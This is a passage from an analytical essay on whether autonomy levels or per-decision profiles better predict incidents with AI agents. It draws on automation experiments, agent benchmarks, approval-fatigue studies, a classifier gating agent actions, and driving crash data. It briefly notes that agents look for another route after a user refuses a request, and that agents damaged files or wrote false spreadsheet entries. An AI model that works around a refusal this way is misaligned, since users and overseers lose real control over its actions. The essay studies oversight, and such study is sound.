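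Writing rules beforehand doesn't seem to solve the problem. In an early sample of 94 people from the same experiment, those who relied on a policy they had written blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed requests as they arose. Only 16 people were in the policy group, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points. If the result holds up, users who move from approving actions to setting boundaries, as between Reavis's Levels 2 and 3, may lose more control than they expect.

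Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure, so a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue more than trust. Agents are also designed to look for another route after a refusal, so refusing a request may not prevent the outcome.

An approval request sometimes gives the user too little information to make a real decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, and the command doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files. A settings file would correctly show that the agent decided in the 80 cases, but it would list most of the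 31 as human decisions, even though the user had no practical way to judge what they were approving.

The newest approval systems don't fit the 0, 1 and 2 entries well either. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in auto mode, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default. An automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. No person approves the action, so the profile entry would be a 2. Yet the classifier blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6% of the same commands. These figures come from the company that sells the product, and one type of planted command can't represent every mistake. But if they are even roughly right, raising an entry from 1 to 2 can make an agent safer, provided the deployer replaces an inattentive person with a good automatic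 check. Dominance would still correctly show that people had given up a decision, but it would be a poor guide to the number of incidents.

### Whether raters agree

A measure is of little use for prediction if raters give the same agent different values. Cihon and colleagues report agreement among their three raters as Fleiss's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Overall kappa was 0.64, which is usually considered substantial. By attribute, it was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human in the loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and only 0.30 for actions. Actions were hard to rate partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework. The low kappa for actions may also overstate the disagreement, because eight of the ten applications ended up in the same category, and kappa can be low in such cases even when raters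 mostly agree.

The human-in-the-loop attribute is the closest of the five to an autonomy level, so its agreement score of 0.65 is modestly encouraging for levels. However, raters scored ten applications on a three-step scale and had specific lines of code to look for. Raters applying five broad descriptions to a finished product might agree less. There seem to be no comparable figures for the scales of Reavis or Feng and colleagues, or for a full profile of seven decision points.

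A profile gives raters more chances to disagree than a single autonomy level does. If two raters match on each of seven entries 90% of the time, independently, they will produce identical profiles only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of the time. Most of the mismatched profiles would differ in only one entry, though, and the raters could see which one and look again. By contrast, two raters who disagree about a level may not discover that one was thinking about planning and the other about execution.

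Automated raters can cover far more cases, but their work is harder to check. In the February study, researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it classified a tool call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits. For the later study of who decides what, Anthropic says its classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on most sessions. But the classifiers and the reference model could make the same mistakes, and the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

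People also agree most easily on the less informative version of a profile. Two people reading the same settings file will probably both enter a 1 for carrying out the action, which correctly records what the deployer assigned. To find out whether the 1 holds in practice, they would have to plant bad requests and count the refusals.

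## Experiments that move one decision at a time

Human-factors researchers have long made automation fail on purpose to see how people respond. In a typical experiment, people manage simulated air traffic with help from automation that at some point stops working or misses something. By varying how much help people get, or at which stage of the work they get it, researchers can test whether recovery depends on how much the automation does or on which decisions it makes.

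### Pooling 18 experiments

In a 2014 paper, four researchers pooled 18 experiments on the four stages of automation to test what they called the lumberjack effect. Just as taller trees fall harder, more automation should help more while it works and hurt more when it fails.

The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the researchers used rankings. They ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated, with fully manual work at the bottom. Then they ranked the same conditions by how well people performed, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference was statistically significant.

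They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which takes the conditions two at a time. Each pair adds a point if the more automated condition had the better result and subtracts one if it had the worse. The total is scaled so that 1 means the rankings match perfectly and −1 means they are opposite. Suppose an experiment has three conditions, and the most automated one beats the other two, which tie. Two of the three pairs add a point and the third is tied in performance, so τ = 2/√(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82. Tau measures how consistent an effect is, not how large, so an improvement of one second gives the same tau as an improvement of one minute, provided both are significant.

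The researchers then averaged tau across experiments:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern fits the lumberjack effect, although the last two results are at the edge of statistical significance.

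These averages can't separate where the automation is from how much of it there is. The researchers' scale counts a later stage as more automation, and systems that automate a later stage usually automate the earlier ones too. If a control centre with radar and conflict prediction adds software that recommends a climb, the automation reaches a later stage and also covers one more task.

### The step from analysis to action

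Six of the experiments compared automation that supported the analysis of information with automation that supported the choice of action. In those six, the average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable once a machine chooses the action for them, perhaps because choosing it themselves keeps them aware of the situation. They recommended that, where recovery matters, people stay involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

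If that is right, it is good evidence for decision profiles, because handing over one particular decision would have worse results than handing over others, and an autonomy level that treated all steps alike would hide the difference.

But the −0.90 rests on only two of the six experiments. The published results for the other four include figures for routine performance but none for performance after a failure. The two recovery figures are −0.82 and −1, which average −0.91. The same three people ran both of those experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis.

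Those two experiments also account for much of the overall result. Without them, the average for recovery shrinks from −0.34 to −0.17, and it is no longer significantly different from zero in a t-test like the original one (p ≈ 0.14, seven experiments). The routine result is more robust because all six experiments contribute to it. Their figures average 0.74, slightly more than the published 0.68, while the other ten average 0.37.

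The researchers found this boundary while looking for anything that might explain why some experiments showed a stronger trade-off. They also checked participants' experience, how many tasks they handled at once and the design of the displays, none of which made a difference. A pattern found this way needs new experiments to confirm it.

### Students and nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning, who want to abandon levels of automation, objected that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two used military personnel, one airline pilots and one air traffic controllers. The four taus for routine performance were −0.82, 0, 1 and 0, which showed no clear pattern. Only the experiment with controllers had a figure for recovery, which was 0. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the predictions may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but they see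 little evidence that they hold for complex work.

A tau of 0 doesn't prove that automation had no effect. One of the military experiments had six participants and the other had three per condition. The 20 air traffic controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.14), so the meta-analysis scored it as a tie.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on professionals in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Licensed crews followed test procedures using a computer system that ran either manually or at one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although the lumberjack effect predicted a fall. The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on performance after a failure.

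Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of them had worked on the meta-analysis. Their most important point was that a plant valve had stuck open while the support system guiding the crews kept working. It would not be surprising if a more automated support system made a broken valve easier to deal with, but that would be little evidence of what happens when the support system itself fails.

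They had four other objections:

- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.
- Only eight crews took part, perhaps too few to detect a real difference.
- The awareness test asked operators which plant readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.

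Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The reply is right that this experiment can't refute the lumberjack effect. But the meta-analysis still has only one result on how professionals recover. Many people who supervise coding or operations agents are professionals, so it is uncertain how far the student results apply to them.

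### When the highlighting fails

Two newer experiments from the University of Western Australia directly tested the step from analysis to action, and their results disagreed. Both used a simulated air traffic task in which people had to spot conflicts (pairs of aircraft that would come too close) and move one of the two aircraft. The lower degree of automation highlighted possible conflicts and left people to judge and resolve them, while the higher degree resolved conflicts by itself.

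In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) split 204 students evenly between the two degrees of automation. Each student handled 30 conflicts, six of which the automation missed. Students using higher-degree automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the missed conflicts, but were about as likely to catch them as the other students. This result partly supports the meta-analysis, and it comes from far more participants than most of the earlier experiments had, although they were again students.

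*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the automation failed only once for each of the 192 participants. This time, a failure of the highlighting did more harm than a failure of the automatic resolution. People who had only highlighting were 42 percentage points more likely to miss the conflict when it failed than people who had only automatic resolution were when that failed. A third group had both. When only the automatic resolution failed, they noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people without highlighting. When both failed, they missed the conflict more often than people who had only automatic resolution.

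Bowden and colleagues suggest that people relied on the highlighting to decide where to look. The number of failures may explain why the two experiments had different results. After the first missed conflict, students in the earlier experiment had a reason to check the rest of the screen, but nobody in the later one got that warning.

This result is hard to reconcile with ranking systems by level of automation, because the group with less automation did worse after the failure. It is also hard to reconcile with a simple rule that the danger begins when a machine chooses the action. Agent A in the online shop has roughly the same role for the maintainer as the highlighting had for those participants. If A overlooks the real cause of the duplicate accounts, the maintainer may never look for it, even though A can't change anything.

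*Impact of automation levels in different information processing* (2026) reports an experiment that raised the level of automation separately at the early stages and the late stages (deciding and acting). Both changes improved performance, but only late-stage automation reduced workload, and it also lowered situation awareness. This supports the idea that it matters which stage is automated. But a person with lower awareness won't necessarily miss a failure, as Bowden and colleagues' participants showed in reverse.

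There seems to be no newer meta-analysis that compares the stages. *Teaming with Technology* (Johnson) pooled studies of automation that shifts work between people and machines as conditions change. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) compared partially automated driving with manual driving. The driving comparison is about the amount of automation, since no stage moves from driver to car separately from the others.

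The older experiments also fit generative AI poorly. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that generative AI automates all four stages at once, for untrained people doing work without clear boundaries. It is an open question whether the lumberjack effect then weakens, grows or changes form.

### Changing who decides

Wu and colleagues, whose list of ten decision functions came up earlier, worked with AI workflows in which a general-purpose language model, the host, normally made every decision. They passed one kind of judgment at a time to Jev, the specialised decision model, which chooses from fixed options or estimates the probability that a result is acceptable. The host still did the rest of the work, such as writing code. They tested six hosts on three benchmarks: 133 questions about documents, 134 household tasks in a text-based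 simulation, and 280 spreadsheet edits.

The clearest reversal came from result verification on the spreadsheets. In the original workflow, no separate check stood between the host and its final answer. Wu and colleagues added one and let either the host itself or Jev do the checking:

| Host | No added check | Host checks | Jev checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.00% | 64.64% | 66.43% |
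| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.93% | 75.36% | 76.43% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 84.29% | 83.57% | 81.79% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86.07% | 82.14% | 82.14% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.86% | 83.93% | 81.07% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 89.29% | 87.14% | 84.64% |

With Jev checking, GPT-5.4 mini completed 18 more tasks than with no check, and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 19 fewer. The middle column shows that much of this change came from adding any check. Mini gained 13 tasks by checking its own work and only five more when Jev did it, a difference that could be chance. Sol lost 11 tasks by checking its own work and another eight with Jev.

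Logs from individual tasks show how a check can help or hurt. In one spreadsheet, mini left a formula where the task needed a finished value. Jev rejected the result, and mini wrote the value. In another, Sol correctly left some cells blank, but Jev rejected the result, and Sol made it wrong by filling the cells with the word "Keep".

The same checker, working equally well, can therefore help a weak host and hurt a strong one, because the strong host has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. In an invented example, a check leads the host to fix 20% of its wrong answers and spoil 5% of its right ones. A host that is right 60% of the time gains 0.2 × 40 = 8 points and loses 0.05 × 60 = 3, for a net gain of 5. A host that is right 88% of the time gains 2.4 points and loses 4.4, for a net loss of 2.

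Wu and colleagues also report that the effect of verification on Sol reverses between benchmarks, but the evidence for this is weaker. On the document questions, Jev's checking beat Sol's own by 0.75 percentage points, or one question out of 133. They compared this with a loss of 6.79 points on the spreadsheets, but that loss was relative to the workflow with no added check. Relative to Sol's own checking, the loss was 2.86 points.

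On the document questions, mini answered 20 correctly in the basic workflow. Adding a step that recalculated answers in code raised that to 28, and then adding a check by either mini or Jev raised it to 29. Someone who compared only the first and last versions could credit Jev with nine extra answers, when eight came from the recalculation.

A decision profile would not record the change from the host's checking to Jev's, because an AI system accepts the result in both cases and the entry stays at 2. Different models in the same position had different results, which is some support for the view that model behaviour matters more than where discretion lies.

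### One decision or several

The household tasks offer a more direct comparison of position and amount. Mini had to find objects, clean or heat them, and put them in the right place. Wu and colleagues handed over five decisions one at a time, then tried some combinations:

| Decisions that Jev made | Tasks mini completed, out of 134 |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| None, but mini could see the full history | 107 |
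| What type of task it was | 98 |
| What to do after a failed action | 97 |
| What to do while holding an object | 104 |
| Whether to pick an object up | 90 |
| Where to search next | 120 |
| Searching and holding | 130 |
| Searching and picking up | 110 |
| Searching, holding and recovering from failures | 128 |

Each of the five single changes handed over one decision, so a count of delegated decisions would not distinguish them, yet the number of completed tasks ranged from 90 to 120. But one decision can involve more work than another. Jev processed about 34,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task when it chose where to search, and about 700 when it identified the type of task. The decisions about holding an object and picking one up are closer in size, so they make a fairer comparison. Jev processed about 12,000 tokens per task for holding and about 10,000 for picking up, but handing over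 the holding decision raised the number of completed tasks by eight, while handing over the picking-up decision lowered it by six.

Jev also had an advantage unrelated to its judgment, because it had access to the full task history while mini normally had access to only the last two steps. The second row of the table controls for this by giving mini the full history. Mini then completed 107 tasks without help, so memory could explain some, but not all, of Jev's success.

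In the logs, mini often appeared to get stuck between finding an object and using it. In one task, which was to clean a knife and put it on a countertop, it picked up the knife, tried to clean it before reaching the sink, and then put it down. When Jev chose the search and decided what to do while the agent held the knife, the agent took it to the sink and finished the task. Stronger hosts rarely got stuck this way, so they had little to gain.

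Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains from single decisions don't reliably predict the gain from a combination. Their main example is the searching and holding pair, but how well it supports that conclusion depends on the baseline. They use the 107 tasks that mini completed with the full history. Against that baseline, holding loses three tasks and searching gains 13, so adding the two changes predicts 117 for the pair, far below the actual 130. However, the setup suggests that mini kept its short memory for the decisions that Jev didn't take over. In that case, 96 is the better baseline. Holding then gains eight tasks and searching gains 24, which predicts 128, two below the actual result.

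When Jev decided only how to recover from failed actions, the number of tasks DeepSeek-v4.1-flash completed fell from 121 to 116. When Jev already made the searching and holding decisions, DeepSeek completed all 134 tasks. Adding the recovery decision reduced that to 122, a drop of 12 tasks instead of five.

Decisions interact because each one determines the situation in which the next is made. In one task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. When Jev chose only where to search, the agent found the clock, picked it up, turned on the lamp and finished. When Jev also decided whether to pick objects up, the agent searched just as well and reached the same desk, but kept deciding not to take the clock until it ran out of steps.

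This is a problem for the expected-loss sum, which treats each decision point as having its own fixed number of decisions and error rate. Moving one decision can change both numbers at the other points. A deployer could still use the sum to describe a workflow that is already running, but would have to test the new combination to predict the effect of a change.

### From failed tasks to incidents

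Neither group of experiments measured incidents with deployed systems. In the human-factors experiments, the researchers decided when the automation would fail, so the results can help estimate the share of mistakes people catch, but not how often mistakes happen. More automation could reduce mistakes in routine work but make the remaining ones harder to catch, and a ranking like tau can't show which effect is larger.

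The benchmarks count all failed tasks equally, whether or not they cause harm. The agent that refused to pick up the alarm clock left everything where it was, while Sol put false entries in a spreadsheet, which would be an incident in a real company's accounts. A cautious agent that often stops without acting could therefore have both a lower success rate and fewer incidents than a bolder one.

Wu and colleagues also never took a decision away from a person. A deployer who lets an agent accept its own work may be replacing a careful reviewer or one who approves everything, and the effect on incidents depends heavily on which. Measuring that effect requires comparing the agent with the reviewer it replaces on the same work, and Wu and colleagues' benchmarks had no such reviewer.

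## What it takes to show that a measure predicts incidents

Evidence about incidents themselves has to come from agents in real use, and it has to cover agents without incidents as well as agents with them. Suppose a researcher collects 100 incidents, looks for what the agents had in common, and finds that in 80 cases the deployer had let the agent execute changes. To tell whether that permission predicts incidents, the researcher also needs to know how common it was among agents without incidents.

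### Incidents and exposure

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, such as miles, sessions or deployments. Dividing incidents by exposure gives a rate, and dividing one group's rate by another's gives the relative risk. If the 100 incidents came from 10,000 deployments in one year, the relative risk depends on how many of those deployments let the agent execute changes:

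| Deployments that allow execution | Incident rate with permission | Incident rate without | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 / 5,000 = 1.6% | 20 / 5,000 = 0.4% | 4 |
| 80% | 80 / 8,000 = 1% | 20 / 2,000 = 1% | 1 |
| 95% | 80 / 9,500 = 0.84% | 20 / 500 = 4% | 0.21 |

The same list of incidents could arise whether a permission is associated with four times the risk, the same risk, or a fifth of the risk. If a share *s* of incidents and a share *d* of deployments have some feature, the relative risk is [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*d* / (1 − *d*)], but a list of incidents gives only *s*. In the review of 290 reports of file damage, for example, users had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases. That would suggest a higher risk with automatic approval if a twentieth of all use ran that way, but a lower risk if half did.

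Deployments may also be the wrong unit. Suppose the half of deployments that allow execution account for 80% of incidents and 80% of sessions. The relative risk is then 4 per deployment and 1 per session. Both are correct. An insurer who covers a company for a year probably wants the per-deployment figure, and an engineer deciding whether to give an agent one more job wants the per-session figure.

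### Reports, definitions and hindsight

The list of incidents may be skewed even if the exposure figures are perfect. People are more likely to notice a deleted table than a poor diagnosis, which may pass for bad luck. Suppose half of deployments let the agent execute actions and this permission makes no difference to risk, but people report 60% of incidents where agents have it and 15% where they don't. The list will then contain four incidents with the permission for every one without, the same 80 out of 100 as before, and the difference in reporting alone will have produced an apparent relative risk of 4.

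The definition of an incident can have the same effect. If a collection includes only harm that an agent caused by its own action, then agents that can't act will have almost no incidents, whatever their advice leads to. Agent A in the online shop might misdiagnose the bug and lead the maintainer to damage the customer table by hand. Many collections would presumably classify that as human error or leave it out.

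Hindsight is a third problem, and it may have affected Teleport's survey, whose respondents judged their own AI systems' privileges after the fact. Raters who know that an agent did damage will probably give it a higher autonomy level than an identical agent that did none, so levels and incidents can correlate for that reason alone. Hindsight can also bias profiles, perhaps more so, because a rater has seven entries to adjust. The remedy is to rate agents from settings saved before any incidents, using raters who don't know which agents later had them.

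Driving automation levels mostly avoid hindsight because makers set them in advance. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, quote the SAE standard's statement that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the maker's design intent. They think this is a weakness, and it may be one for describing what drivers do, but it is a strength for testing predictions.

### Comparing the level with the profile

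If the level is computed from the profile, then even with good records, finding that a statistical model of the profile fits them more closely than a model of the level does not show that profiles predict incidents better. The level can be written as *L* = *f*(*P*), where *P* is the profile. Any forecast *g*(*L*) is then also a forecast from the profile, *g*(*f*(*P*)). The profile therefore always contains at least as much information as the level, so a sufficiently flexible profile model will always fit the old data at least as well.

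(This holds only if the level really is a function of the profile. A level that reflects something else, such as how often the agent reports to its user, could contain information that the profile lacks.)

A measure should be judged by how accurately it predicts incidents in new deployments, and a detailed profile can do worse on this test than a simpler forecast. For example, say there are 1,000 deployments, each with a different profile, and every agent has the same 2% chance of an incident in a year. In the first year, 20 have one. A model with a separate rate for each profile will assign a 100% chance of an incident to those 20 profiles and 0% to the other 980, which fits the first year perfectly. In the second year, about 20 of the same 1,000 profiles will again have incidents, but on average fewer than one of them will be among the original 20. If we score each forecast by its squared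 error, predicting 2% for every deployment gives an average error of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, while the detailed model's average error is exactly twice that. The detailed model has overfitted, meaning that it has treated chance events from one year as lasting differences between profiles.

Testing the seven entries separately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A model that gives each decision point its own effect and adds the effects up has to estimate 15 numbers (a baseline, and two for each of the seven points), while a model that uses a six-step level has to estimate six. Twenty incidents are too few to estimate 15 numbers well. So when records are scarce, the level may well forecast better even though it contains less information. That result wouldn't show that decision points don't matter.

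The choice of new deployments also matters. Deployments at the same company tend to be similar, so a detailed profile may predict incidents by identifying which companies are careful. Testing the forecasts on companies whose data wasn't used to build them guards against this. Holding back the most recent months as well would show whether the forecasts remain accurate when the AI models change. The same test should include the third view, represented by a forecasting model that uses only the agent's access and which AI model it runs on. If adding the profile to that forecasting model doesn't improve its forecasts, deployers could reasonably skip the profile when forecasting incidents.

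### How many deployments it takes

Suppose 1% of deployments in one group have an incident each year and 2% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a test at the 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

deployments. Here *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.02 are the two incident rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The answer is 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300 in each group, watched for a year. The researcher would expect about 23 incidents in one group and 46 in the other.

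That number assumes a doubling of risk, which is a large effect. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, as they might be for serious incidents, each group needs about 23,500. Testing all seven decision points also requires larger groups, because seven independent tests at the 5% level have a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. Tightening each test to compensate raises the original 2,300 to about 3,700. The formula also assumes that deployments fail independently, but one bad model update could cause incidents at hundreds of companies in a week.

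A comparison between two groups stays uncertain if one of them is small, however large the other is. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, illustrates this with a class of 20 students, 10 of whom fail a test that 30% of students fail across the district. The difference isn't statistically significant. Comparing the class with 100,000 students instead of 1,000 hardly helps, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 20. Likewise, if only 200 deployments let an agent accept its own work, records from 50,000 other deployments won't make up for the small sample.

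### Crash reports without miles

Road vehicles come closest to meeting these requirements. Makers assign automation levels beforehand, crashes are hard to hide, and at least one company publishes its mileage.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes in which driving automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The data in NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* run from June 2025 to May 2026. For planning purposes, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates 3,704 crash reports a year for Level 2 systems and 5,425 for automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). Someone who treated these reports as a list of incidents might conclude that systems at higher levels crash more.

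The two numbers aren't comparable, though. A Level 2 crash is reportable only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a car strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. An automated driving system's crash is also reportable if a vehicle needs towing, as are many crashes with only property damage. NHTSA expects 2,615 of the 5,425 reports to be of the less serious kind. Companies also learn about crashes in different ways. Driverless cars carry sensors that record nearly everything, while the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may hear of a crash only if the owner gets in touch. NTSB (2026), the US accident investigators' report on two fatal crashes, lists manufacturers' poor awareness of crashes as a safety issue.

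Exposure data are also missing. NHTSA notes that millions of vehicles have Level 2 systems, but companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. It also says that, under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported a Level 2 system as an automated driving system, or the reverse. Carmakers made these mistakes with levels that have had a published standard since 2014, so companies rating their own agents will probably make more.

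### Driverless taxis

Because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, researchers can calculate its crash rate. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did this for July 2021 to December 2024. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. They began with 977 separate incidents involving Level 4 vehicles from several companies and removed those that weren't on a public road, weren't crashes or happened while a person was driving, which left 736. They then read each description and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of these crashes to the police.

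Driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes that passed this test in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, again excluding freeways, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

Whether the driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers depends on what counts as a crash. Before the police-report test was applied, the sample contained 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or about 7.4 per million miles, nearly double the human rate. Most were trivial bumps that drivers of ordinary cars would not report to the police. The stricter count is fairer, but it relies on three researchers' judgement of short and often redacted descriptions. People who collect incidents involving AI agents will face the same choice when they decide, for example, whether to count a file that was deleted and restored within a minute.

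Waymo's own figures go up to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million driverless miles. They put crashes with any reported injury at 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, and crashes in which any airbag deployed at 0.29 against 1.61. Waymo has an interest in the result and adjusts the human injury rate upwards for crashes that people don't report. But its 82% reduction in injury crashes is very close to the 81% that Teoh and colleagues found without that adjustment. (About half of the Waymo cars in their 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt.)

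These rates are specific to Waymo and shouldn't be attributed to Level 4 as a whole. Cruise also ran Level 4 taxis, and its driverless cars had 41 crashes that met the police-report test, 38 of them in 2023, the year it stopped driverless operation. Cruise's mileage isn't available, so nobody can tell whether its crash rate was high. Crash rates also vary greatly by location. By Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If a researcher didn't adjust for this difference, a fleet in San Francisco could easily look three times as dangerous as an equally good fleet in Phoenix.

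### Partial automation

The best evidence at Level 2 comes from comparing cars of the same model with and without the feature. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), also from IIHS, did this for Nissan and BMW cars, using police-reported crashes from 17 states and mileage estimated from odometer readings. It concentrated on limited-access highways, where drivers use these systems most. On those roads, Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 26% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with only automatic emergency braking.

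But Cicchino also found that the same cars had 43% fewer rear-end crashes on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use the system. A feature can't prevent crashes while it is off, so something else about those cars or their owners was probably responsible for at least part of the difference. The effect on lane-departure crashes was also larger in the dark, which suggests that some of the cars with partial automation had better headlights.

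Researchers could use this check in studies of agents. If companies that let an agent merge code without review have fewer incidents, they could also look at the same companies' read-only agents, which merge nothing. If those agents have fewer incidents too, the difference is probably due to the companies being more careful rather than to the merge permission.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Cicchino summarises studies by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation. On BMWs, emergency braking with collision warning was associated with 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. The reduction was 25% when the cars also had adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, and adding lane centring, which makes the system Level 2, brought no further benefit. Even the Level 1 gain is doubtful, because BMW fitted a better emergency braking system to the cars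 with cruise control. In a partial exception, a 2018 IIHS report linked Tesla's Autopilot to fewer collision claims, but not to fewer claims of other kinds. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports that the benefits on Mazdas grew as the maker bundled more features, but the bundles mix cruise control with emergency braking and warnings.

Emergency braking has the clearest effect in this research, cutting rear-end crashes roughly in half, but SAE's driving automation scale excludes it. Recording only a car's SAE level would therefore miss the feature that best predicts rear-end crashes.

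Road type can also make a system look safer when it has no effect on safety. According to Cicchino, interstates accounted for 26% of miles driven in the US in 2021 but only 10% of crashes, so their crash rate per mile was about a third of that on other roads. If drivers used a Level 2 system only on interstates, it would appear to cut crashes per mile by 68% compared with driving elsewhere, even if it did nothing for safety. Waymo's measured advantage also happens to be 68%, but it doesn't have this flaw because the researchers excluded freeways from both sides of the comparison.

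### Does the crash rate follow the level?

Put side by side, the results look like this. A ratio below 1 means fewer crashes than the comparison group had.

| Level | System | Comparison | Roads | Crashes | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nissan adaptive cruise control | Same model, emergency braking only | Limited-access | Rear-end | 0.90 (0.69–1.18) |
| 2 | Nissan partial automation | Same model, emergency braking only | Limited-access | Rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
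| 2 | BMW partial automation | Similar models, lane-departure prevention only | Limited-access | Lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) |
| 4 | Waymo, driverless | All human drivers | No freeways | All police-reportable | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |

The table has no row for Level 3 because such cars are very rare. It also has none for Level 5 because, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), such cars don't exist yet.

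The first three rows can't establish the apparent fall in the ratios as the level rises, given the slow-road results and the wide intervals. The last row differs from them in almost every respect. It covers different roads and different kinds of crash. One company owns and maintains Waymo's cars and chooses where they go, and the cars carry expensive sensors, whereas private owners drive the Nissans and BMWs. The comparison group also differs, because it includes drunk drivers and old cars without emergency braking. The records fit both a crash rate that falls steadily as the level rises and one that stays flat through Level 2 and then drops.

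The second pattern would fit a simpler explanation, that safety depends on who watches the road. The driver does up to Level 2, and the system does at Level 4. Canellas and Haga argue that Level 2 gives people the tasks engineers couldn't automate. The main one is monitoring a machine that nearly always works, which they say people can't keep up for long. There is good evidence that drivers struggle with it. Studies that Cicchino reviews found that drivers looked away more often and for longer with partial automation on. In March 2026 the NTSB concluded that overreliance on Ford's hands-free Level 2 system had contributed to two fatal crashes. In one of them, the NTSB also cited impairment, likely phone use, a speed about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and a Ford design that permitted the speeding. The decision about how fast to go was therefore part of the cause of that crash, along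 with poor monitoring.

Cicchino didn't find that Level 2 cars crash more than similar cars without the feature, as we might expect if monitoring were as bad as this argument suggests. But her data show only whether a car had the system, not whether it was on. In a field test of Volvos that she cites, drivers used partial automation for 8% to 20% of their highway miles on average. If BMW drivers used theirs for 10%, a system that doubled the crash rate while it was on would raise the car's overall highway crash rate by only 10%, and the BMW interval includes increases of up to 17%. So these studies can't rule out either a useful Level 2 system or a fairly dangerous one.

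The driving records also can't show whether monitoring predicts crashes better than the level does, because the level already includes monitoring. Separating the two would require comparing vehicles at the same level with different people or systems doing the monitoring.

When Waymo tests its cars with a person behind the wheel, the system is still Level 4, but someone is supervising it. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that passed the police-report test, 25 happened in supervised operation and 64 in driverless operation. The two crash rates can't be compared, because Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless operation. That comparison would be much fairer than comparing a Nissan with a robotaxi, although the supervised cars may have been testing new software or driving in unfamiliar places.

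In April, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage from every fleet and to record the exact SAE level in use instead of grouping Levels 3 to 5. NHTSA declined in May to change the order. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it could still ask for mileage and the exact level when it investigates a particular case.

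## Incidents with coding agents

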